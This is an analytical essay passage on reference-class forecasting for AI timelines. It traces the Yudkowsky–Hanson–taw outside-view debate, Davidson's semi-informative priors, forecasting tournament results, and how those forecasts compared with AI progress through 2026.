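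In November 2008 Yudkowsky called his alternative the weak inside view. It means reasoning from causes to a rough conclusion, without dates or numbers, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side. His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, which he took as doubling every 18 months. Engineers thinking at human speed produced that trend. If minds a million times faster took over their work, he argued, progress ought to speed up, regardless of the past trend. One reader objected that chip designers already needed more help from computers with each generation to keep up the pace, because they had made the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky's conclusion may still be right, but the objection shows that a causal argument can easily omit a relevant cause.

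taw asked in 2009 whether there was any evidence that the weak inside view is "at least considerably better than pure chance" where neither past cases nor precise calculation can help. taw strongly doubted it, and so did Hanson, who said he would defer to systematic data. Yudkowsky had already admitted that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which this kind of reasoning had clashed with a trend. The challenge was fair, and nobody in that discussion met it. But taw had no such evidence either for outside views of events that would transform the world.

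In his February 2010 reply to the Singularity essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a forecaster can rely on past cases alone when there are many of them, the new case resembles them as closely as they resemble each other, and similar forces are at work each time. The students' homework meets these conditions, and he compared it to drawing another ball from the same barrel. Hanson's transitions fail the first condition because there are only three or four of them. The prophecies taw cites are numerous, but they meet the last condition only if the forces that made preachers wrong also act on forecasts about computers. Wishful thinking plausibly affects both kinds of forecast, but it is much less plausible that the same forces govern the machines themselves.

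In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky also proposes a reference class of his own. He groups self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human designers, which suggests that anyone who expects business as usual will look "pathetically overconservative". He declines to rely on this comparison because, whatever happens, people will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the class that predicted it. His main complaint is that taw and Hanson used experiments on homework to cast doubt on any further argument about AI.

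Hanson thought this unfair to him. He wrote in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, and that warning that a kind of argument tends to be weak is different from ending the conversation. He described a continuum from outside views, which use abstractions close to the surface of things, to inside views, which use internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. The real issue, he argued, is how well grounded the abstractions are. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but said that the 2008 post had done so and that taw had done it "even more blatantly". The charge of halting debate fits taw better than Hanson, since taw had set aside arguments for cryonics merely because they took the inside view.

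Hanson also suggested that, to continue the debate, each side should say what its abstractions leave out, why leaving it out is reasonable, and how well other people have done using those abstractions. Yudkowsky would have to do this for "intelligence" and "self-improving", and taw for "new world".

### Rules for choosing

Commenters on taw's two posts proposed several rules for choosing a class. Roko recommended a simple boundary, because a forecaster can draw a complicated one to include the cases they want. "Actions that people believe will give them more than 200 years of life" is simple, and groups cryonics with elixirs. But Roko noted that cryonics does better in a class that is about as simple, medical interventions with a well-accepted scientific theory behind them. The rule therefore makes cheating harder but doesn't determine which of the two classes to use. taw also wanted people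 to agree on the class beforehand, which would have ruled out taw's later reply that only sudden new worlds count.

Another commenter wanted classes that are "hard to vary", so that a small change in the definition does not reverse the forecast. A user called Jonii tested taw's classes this way by replacing promises of eternal life with technologies that people thought could prolong a patient's life, or new worlds with enormous changes in society. Either change removes the record of failure. taw could answer that these changes are not small. Hanson's class does better under this rule, because his two models both predict another speed-up, though they differ on its size.

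In a third proposal, a commenter argued that outside views mainly show that people with detailed plans are overconfident, so the comparison cases should have had detailed plans too. This commenter rejected promises of eternal life and beliefs in almost omnipotent beings, and kept predictions based on technology that does not yet exist. The rule would probably drop the Ghost Dance from taw's new worlds and keep revolutionary socialism, which had an elaborate theory of how its new world would arrive. The record would then be shorter, though not obviously better. This rule has the best justification of those proposed, because it selects cases that were open to the same overconfidence.

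cousin_it took a simpler recommendation from the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*: intersect the proposed classes to get a smaller and more relevant one. Cryonics would then go with promises of very long life that also relied on future technology and had some scientific basis. The drawback is that few cases remain. If there were three and all had failed, Laplace's rule would give the next one a 20% chance, mostly because of its starting assumption.

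SilasBarta preferred to use every class that fits, adjusting the probability for each in turn and discounting for overlap between classes. The discount matters for taw's essay because many promises of a new world also promised eternal life, so counting both records in full would count the same failures twice. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed more broadly that forecasters combine several inside-view and outside-view models and adjust the result. Suppose a forecaster gets 1% from taw's classes and 50% from Hanson's, and gives taw's four times the weight. The weighted average is about 11%. The forecaster still has to defend the weights, but a rival class shifts the estimate without replacing it.

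In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo advised people to stop saying "outside view." The phrase had originally meant reference class forecasting, but people had come to use it for other methods too, including extending trends and deferring to experts. One model of when advanced AI would arrive appeared on both his list of things people called outside views and his list of inside views. He wanted forecasters to name the method they were using, so that people would not treat evidence for one method as support for the others. taw was using reference classes, so the argument would survive this advice, but only as the claim that people who expected a sudden new world have so far been wrong, and that people who expect one now are probably wrong for similar reasons. Supporting that claim would require counting the past predictions that failed and those that came true, and explaining why the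 failures happened and why the same reasons would apply now.

Hanson wanted to test such rules instead of arguing about them. In the comments on taw's 2009 post, he proposed collecting past disputes, coding each for the features that people recommend, recording who turned out to be right, and checking which rules the data support. In the comments on the 2010 essay, he asked for a similar dataset of big long-term forecasts about science and technology, but neither discussion produced one.

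## Reference classes in later AI forecasts, and how they turned out

### Counting old predictions of AI

By 2012 a dataset of roughly the kind Hanson wanted existed, though only for AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched the literature and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) concentrated on the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. Stuart Armstrong, who had commented on taw's post about contrarianism, reduced each of these to a single year. He used the middle of a range, or the year by which someone gave a 50% chance. For phrases such as "within thirty years", he had to guess whether the writer meant a range or a deadline.

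The predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction, whenever it was made, was that AI was about two decades away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and amateurs. The fifteen predictions that had already failed, most of them made before interest in AI slumped in the 1980s and 1990s, showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise did not detectably improve the predictions. They had expected this, since experts do best at tasks that give them quick feedback, and someone who predicts AI decades ahead gets none.

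They also tested a sharper version of Kevin Kelly's observation about lifespans, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's remaining lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those (22%) gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. This is evidence against the sharper version, though it may still be true that most dates fall somewhere within the predictor's lifetime.

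This dataset contains fifteen failures and no successes, which is a strong reason to ignore predicted dates but little evidence about whether anyone will ever build the machine. It therefore supports taw less than it appears to. Laplace's rule would give the next dated prediction a 1/17 chance, or about 6%, of being right about the date. That chance could be low even if the machine will eventually be built. If people in every decade predict that it will arrive in twenty years, they will all be wrong until about twenty years before it arrives, and then they will be right.

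Armstrong and Sotala also suggested a check for outside views that have too few cases to score, such as Hanson's growth modes. The forecaster asks whether the pattern would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. For example, if the Industrial Revolution needed Protestantism, and Protestantism was a fluke that depended on Martin Luther, then a model in which industry is the next step in a regular sequence must be wrong. They thought that Hanson's model conflicted with many such plausible assumptions, whereas Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe.

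### Several reference classes in one forecast

The commenters of 2010 had answered one reference class with another, but Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used several at once and wrote down what each implied. His *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting usually taken as the start of AI research. Each year this person learns only how much effort has gone into AI and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked what this person should believe in 2021.

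Laplace's rule gives a first answer. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%. Davidson rejected this because the rule starts from a 50% chance of success in the very first year. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. He therefore let the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is

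1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*).

The number *v* controls how fast failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually set it to 1. With *N* = 2, the formula gives Laplace's answer. With *N* = 300, his central choice, 64 years of failure reduce the annual chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%.

He used four reference classes to choose *N*.

| Reference class | Chance of success in the first year | Davidson's view of the class |
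|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | most informative |
| Technologies with a transformative effect on work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | weakly informative |
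| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least informative |

The first class rests on 11 successful projects, which took a median of 75 years. Like the lists that commenters had offered taw, it includes only successes, and Davidson tried to correct for this in his lower estimate. The second class is the closest to taw's new worlds. Davidson used it to express the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic, but it limited the annual chance of AGI only mildly. His result differs from taw's because taw counted predictions of new worlds and found no successes, while Davidson counted transformations that had happened, assumed there had been two, and estimated how often they occur.

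Davidson then averaged over models that measured effort in calendar years, researchers' working years and computing power, and he reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. His central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036. The choice of unit raised the reference class problem again, because it changed the 2036 estimate a great deal. With the same central starting chance, counting years gave 4%, counting researchers' time gave 8%, and counting computing power gave 15%.

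One of his results bears directly on taw's argument. In this model, a long run of failures only slightly lowers a forecast that was modest to begin with. Anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% had to base that figure mainly on a belief, held before research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson also considered the objection that the count should start in 5000 BC, because people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, the chance by 2036 drops from 4.2% to 0.22%. But there was very little technical progress in ancient times, and when Davidson weighted each year by the growth or population of its time, the chance was about 3%. The same correction would apply to taw's "huge" classes, which reach back to ancient prophecies, if the question is what people can build.

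A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, called the model "useless" because nobody can say what a first trial of building AGI would be. Davidson had anticipated a similar objection, and argued that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a spread of dates, which depends mostly on the inputs. A more damaging weakness, which he listed himself, is that the model ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI. In the central version based on calendar years, the annual chance of AGI falls from 1/364 at the end of 2020 to 1/370 at the end of 2026, however much AI systems improve between those dates.

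### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts on shorter-term questions. The participants argued in teams, wrote down their reasons, and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

taw's argument turned up in the teams' notes. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, quotes one team that traced its disagreements to a choice between extending recent trends and taking a long view. On the long view, AI had been around for some 75 years, "with many optimistic predictions in that time period". Another team, quoted in Hadshar's companion post on AI risk, wrote that AI enthusiasts had a record of "extreme optimism". Others named Kurzweil as someone whose bold claims had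 not come true.

The superforecasters were more sceptical than the AI experts. Their median date for an "advanced AI" that could pass four demanding tests was 2060, against the experts' 2046. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. The experts gave 9%, though only five of them answered that question.

Forecasts also varied widely with the wording of the question. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be a cheap and complete substitute for human labour, or would change the world as much as such a substitute would. They gave only a 3.8% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year by then. They evidently thought that very capable machines could exist without suddenly transforming the world, whereas taw's essay had treated the two together.

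The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 concerned what AI systems could do. Three were about standard tests, and the fourth was about a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached that score in July 2025.

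| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (long reading passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. All four outcomes followed largely from the rapid improvement of language models, so the errors are not independent: anyone who underestimated that improvement would have been wrong about all four.

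The teams' notes give some support to the idea that the outside view caused the errors on test scores, but the notes that Hadshar quotes are about AGI and catastrophe. The same people also expected too much of green technology, an error they would not have made if they had simply assumed that little ever changes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

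Across all the scored questions, two mechanical rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, also did better than the individual forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. taw's advice works best under those conditions, which AI did not meet in those years. Relying on the old record of AI predictions probably contributed to the superforecasters' larger miss, but nobody has shown how much. The miss also doesn't settle who was right about the larger dangers, because accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk.

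Forecasters did better over a shorter period, once fast progress was obvious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers in a survey with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 62% and the best score was 82%. At the Olympiad, AI systems went from gold in 2025 to perfect scores in July 2026, according to *Hurtling through 2026*.

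### False alarms and obsolete base rates

Outside the tournaments, the argument from past failures has survived mostly in a cruder form. *The doomers were right*, an essay from October 2025, restates it before responding. The argument is that people once said television would destroy reading and coffee shops would destroy the social order, but the world thrived, so we should distrust anyone who wants to halt a new technology. The essay notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun had compared fears of AI doom to fears about coffee.

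This argument is weaker than taw's. taw at least defined classes by what people had predicted, whereas coffee and television are listed because the fears about them look silly now. One could as easily list tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little for decades. To forecast from either list, someone would have to count false alarms and neglected dangers by the same rule, and nobody has. Such lists also bear only on whether a technology will do harm, not on whether superhuman AI is possible, which taw also doubted.

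The religious comparison has also lasted. *The Rage of the AI Guy* describes people as "waiting for the AI rapture to arrive". Its subtitle makes a better point, that readers should observe the world around them. Anyone who looks at the present state of the economy is using evidence about AI itself and does not need the comparison with religion.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more useful sceptical case by comparing AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which changed the economy over decades because firms and institutions had to reorganise around them. This reference class includes technologies that succeeded, so it is compatible with AI becoming very powerful. It counts against sudden change, and suddenness was the feature taw had come to rely on.

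The August 2025 LessWrong post *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* takes the opposite side from taw. It argues that people still judge how hard a project will be from experience gained before AI could help, and that those base rates are becoming as obsolete as "estimates of travel time from the age ...". The post borrows taw's vocabulary by calling such cases "unclassreferenceable phenomena", and it repeats Yudkowsky's phrase "pathetically overconservative" to describe anyone who sticks to the old figures.

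This must be right for some kinds of work, since how long people took without a tool is a poor guide to how long they will take with it. But someone committing the planning fallacy would say the same thing. The problem is easy to fix here, because a person who finishes ten projects with the help of AI has a new reference class within months, but a forecaster of the Singularity can't collect one that way.

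### taw's claims in December 2026

taw's doubts about AI have aged worst. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (November 2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, gave a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 running at high effort.

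That same month Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because the solution needed an insight that nobody yet had.

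Whether this amounts to superhuman AI depends on how the term is defined, and taw never defined it. Claude helped to prove something that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, but Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of a professional on more than half of the freelance projects. taw put human-level AI among predictions that rely on technology "nowhere near" existence. That was fair in 2010 but plainly no longer is, so a forecaster who follows taw's method now has to find another reference class for human-level AI.

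The development also counts against taw's view that people can't reliably pick out unusual events beforehand. Many of the readers taw was addressing had picked out this one. They had also picked out cryonics and a sudden Singularity, so one correct prediction does not make them reliable, but taw had counted no successes for predictions of this kind.

taw's doubt about a sudden new world has held up so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". This is far from the economy doubling in weeks that Hanson's growth modes suggest. Vinge's 2023 date for the Singularity has passed, adding another failed prediction, while Kurzweil's 2045 date remains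 open.

An ordinary economy in 2026 is only modest evidence for taw's view, because people who expect a sudden change also expect things to look fairly ordinary until shortly before it. It is stronger evidence against the view that machines as capable as today's would transform the economy as soon as they appeared.

No almost omnipotent being has appeared, and AI systems are far from almost omnipotent, since they fail at most of the freelance work they attempt. No one has been revived from cryonic storage either. This would be expected whether or not cryonics works, because customers are paying to be stored until the necessary medicine exists, and their contracts set no deadline for that.
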